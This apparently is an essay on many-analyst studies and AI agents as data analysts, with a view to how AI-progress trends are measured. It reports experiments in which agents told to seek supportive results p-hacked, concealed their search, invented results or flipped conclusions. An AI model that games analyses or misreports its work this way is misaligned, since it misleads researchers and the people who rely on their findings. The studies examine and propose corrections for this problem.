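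In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect, and no two made the same set of major decisions. Breznau and colleagues tried to catalogue every decision, but the decisions they recorded explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. This suggests that the important choices are hard to list in advance, although some of the unexplained variation may come from combinations of choices that their fits missed.

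Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a stock market using the same trading data. The teams' estimates differed from each other by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within one team's analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, which means few questions will ever be studied this way.

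### AI agents as the analysts

AI agents (AI models that write and run code on their own) cost far less than human analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets: the soccer records, a long-running survey of American voters, and a randomized trial in which METR measured how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Each dataset came with a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, so the agents couldn't disagree by answering different questions. They still had to clean the data, choose control variables and a type of fit, and decide whether the results supported the hypothesis.

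Bertran and colleagues ran agents on two Claude models and two Qwen models, and gave each agent one of five personas. One persona doubted the hypothesis, one was neutral and one expected it to be true. The other two instructed the agent to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these also told it not to mention this search in its report.

A separate AI model then read the transcripts of all 4,946 runs and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or other serious faults. About 67% passed. The pass rate ranged from 52% for Qwen3 Coder to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two searching personas failed more than half the time.

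Even among the runs that passed, agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. On the voter survey, agents given the most extreme searching persona found support for the hypothesis 34 percentage points more often than agents given the sceptical one. On METR's trial, the gap was 66 points. Most of the shift came from the instructions to search, since a persona that only believed or doubted the hypothesis changed the results modestly. Switching AI models also changed how often agents found support.

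### Choices that nobody listed

To classify the agents' decisions in the soccer data, Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of 21 categories. A third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted fitted none of them. ForkSCOPE, a tool that Balaji and colleagues built, starts from the code instead:

1. An AI model goes through each script and marks every line as either part of an analytic decision or not. It also links each decision to any sentence in the written report that describes it.
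2. It groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did.
3. It works out which options are rivals by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. An analyst can drop players who have no skin-tone rating and also control for their position, so those are separate choices. Nobody can both drop those players and fill in their missing ratings, so those are two answers to one choice.

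A person then reviews the cases that the tool can't settle.

ForkSCOPE recovered 317 choices, with 777 options in total, from 204 of the agents' soccer analyses and 19 by Silberzahn's teams. Most of the choices were rare, and only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and split them substantially between options. But 60% of the choices that came up most often had no counterpart in the fixed list.

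The tool also found that 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. In an analysis of AI trends, the rule for what counts as a record could easily be one of these.

Balaji and colleagues have tried ForkSCOPE on only one dataset. When they repeated its final grouping step on identical input, the number of choices varied between about 281 and 317, although the common ones were stable. ForkSCOPE can show an analyst which choices to list, but its list, like the catalogue from the 73 teams, explains little yet about why estimates differ. A fit using 36 of the choices predicted about 29% of the variation in the agents' verdicts but only 8% of the variation in their (logged) odds ratios.

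### Why peer review barely reduced disagreement

Gao and Xiao repeated much of Menkveld's design with 150 Claude agents and ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. For some hypotheses, a single choice caused most of the disagreement among the agents. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling 4.6% a year.

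In the second stage, each agent received written reviews from other AI agents and could revise its work. The spread of estimates hardly changed for any of the six hypotheses. After the reviews, 42% of the agents switched to a different measure, but they switched in all directions. On market efficiency, 39% moved towards the middle of the estimates and 43% moved away from it. A reviewer can point out a mistake, but counting dollars and counting shares are both legitimate, so a review gives no reason for everyone to settle on one.

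In the third stage, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The spread fell by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same type of measure, largely because they copied the reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If one measure had been clearly better, the switching should have gone mostly one way. Analysts who have already seen METR's chart face a similar temptation to copy it.

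### A multiverse built by agents

Gao and Xiao concluded that a crowd of agents mostly rediscovers the same few choices, so they designed an "agentic multiverse analysis" that gives each agent a separate job. The first agent reproduces a published result. The second lists every choice it can find in the paper, data and code. The third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using criteria from Simonsohn and colleagues, and sets the significance test before any new estimates exist. The fourth runs the combinations of the most important valid options, and the fifth checks the fourth's code.

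They applied this to ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from zero to 78%. In five of the papers, an explicit claim of robustness failed when tested on the paper's own data.

The outcome depends heavily on which AI model does the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated all ten assessments and reached the same overall verdict on six. In three of the other four, it chose a different significance test. In the fourth, it never proposed a control for earlier trends that the first team of agents had included in every specification, and the share of supportive specifications was 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several AI models, which would help with omissions but wouldn't settle which significance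 test is right.

In a February 2026 blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman noted that anyone can already ask an AI agent to replicate a paper and then vary its decisions. This might make peer review more informative, or it might filter out innovative work in favour of safe, incremental results. Hullman sees no reason why researchers should agree more easily on a whole multiverse than on a single analysis. Running the specifications takes less work with automation, but people still have to decide which ones belong together and what their spread means.

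### Cheap searches for a preferred result

The same agents make it easy to find a favourable specification. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, for example for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and then reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them widened as they explored and again when they chose what to report. On the immigration data, the gap reached 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views.

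An AI reviewer passed 86% of these reports. Human experts assessed a sample of 40, and 31 of those reports passed with most of the experts who assessed them. Each search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than two cents per specification.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also used the immigration data, but found that giving agents an anti-immigration belief didn't detectably change their estimates. One likely reason is that Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the specifications each agent ran, while Miao and colleagues compared the one each agent chose to report. The two teams also used different AI models, so it is unclear how much a stated belief matters in general.

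Telling the agents to select supportive results had a much clearer effect on one of them. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although the estimates hardly changed. In many of those runs, the agent never stated in advance what would count as support. For OpenAI's Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Two analyses of AI progress could likewise find the same slopes and still disagree about whether progress "accelerated", which is another reason to report the slopes.

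Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured the problem on simulated data with no real effects. When they asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", four AI models reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Their remedy uses an advantage that agents have over people, which is that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again as if it had never seen the data. They rerun the agent on many subsamples and calculate

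λ = (how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks at least as favourable) / (how often it picks that analysis overall)

The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If an agent is twice as likely to pick an analysis when the result looks good, λ is 2 and a p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.08. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. The correction relies on large samples, though, and subsamples of a dozen AI models would probably be too small.

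### Using this for AI trends

ErnestScribbler, Moss, Nguyen and Fithian, and others have already reanalyzed METR's public data. Together, their reanalyses resemble an unplanned many-analyst study, but the analysts chose themselves, often because they doubted something specific, and they asked different questions. The spread of their results therefore doesn't measure how much competent analysts would disagree about one estimand.

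None of the agent studies described here used a dataset of AI trends. The closest dataset is from METR's trial with programmers, which compares working times with and without AI tools and contains no trend. Personas changed the agents' conclusions most on this dataset.

Having AI agents run 200 analyses of the record time horizon since 2023 would cost $336, at $1.68 each. The most useful result would probably be a list of the choices the agents made in their code, since the distribution of their doubling-time estimates would depend on the AI models and instructions used.

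AI agents may already know the answer. In pilot runs on the soccer data, they often reached the published conclusion before looking at the data. Researchers could test for this by removing the AI models' names, spacing out the release dates until the true doubling time is 12 months, and counting how many agents still report seven months.

Shared habits are harder to remove. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of Menkveld's human teams calculated relative changes, which no agent did. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that Claude Code and Codex chose specifications more like each other's than like those of human researchers. If 200 agents all fitted an exponential to METR's horizons, that would be only weak evidence that the exponential is the right curve.

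An advocate could also tell an agent to find the strongest evidence of acceleration. From the six refits of the ECI record, the agent could pick the one showing a speed-up of 8.5 times, while a sceptic's agent could pick the one showing 1.1 times. Either report might pass review, because each step is defensible. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts, which would reveal such an instruction but not any discarded runs.

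Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another path through the analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value would flag the 8.5 if most agents found much less. However, the m-value depends on which agents and prompts supply the other paths, so, like a share of specifications, it can be mistaken for a real probability.

A stricter check would give the agents the same prompt but with artificial scores that grow at a steady rate, like those in the joint test for acceleration. The larger the share of agents that still report an acceleration, the less weight the same claim about the real scores would deserve.
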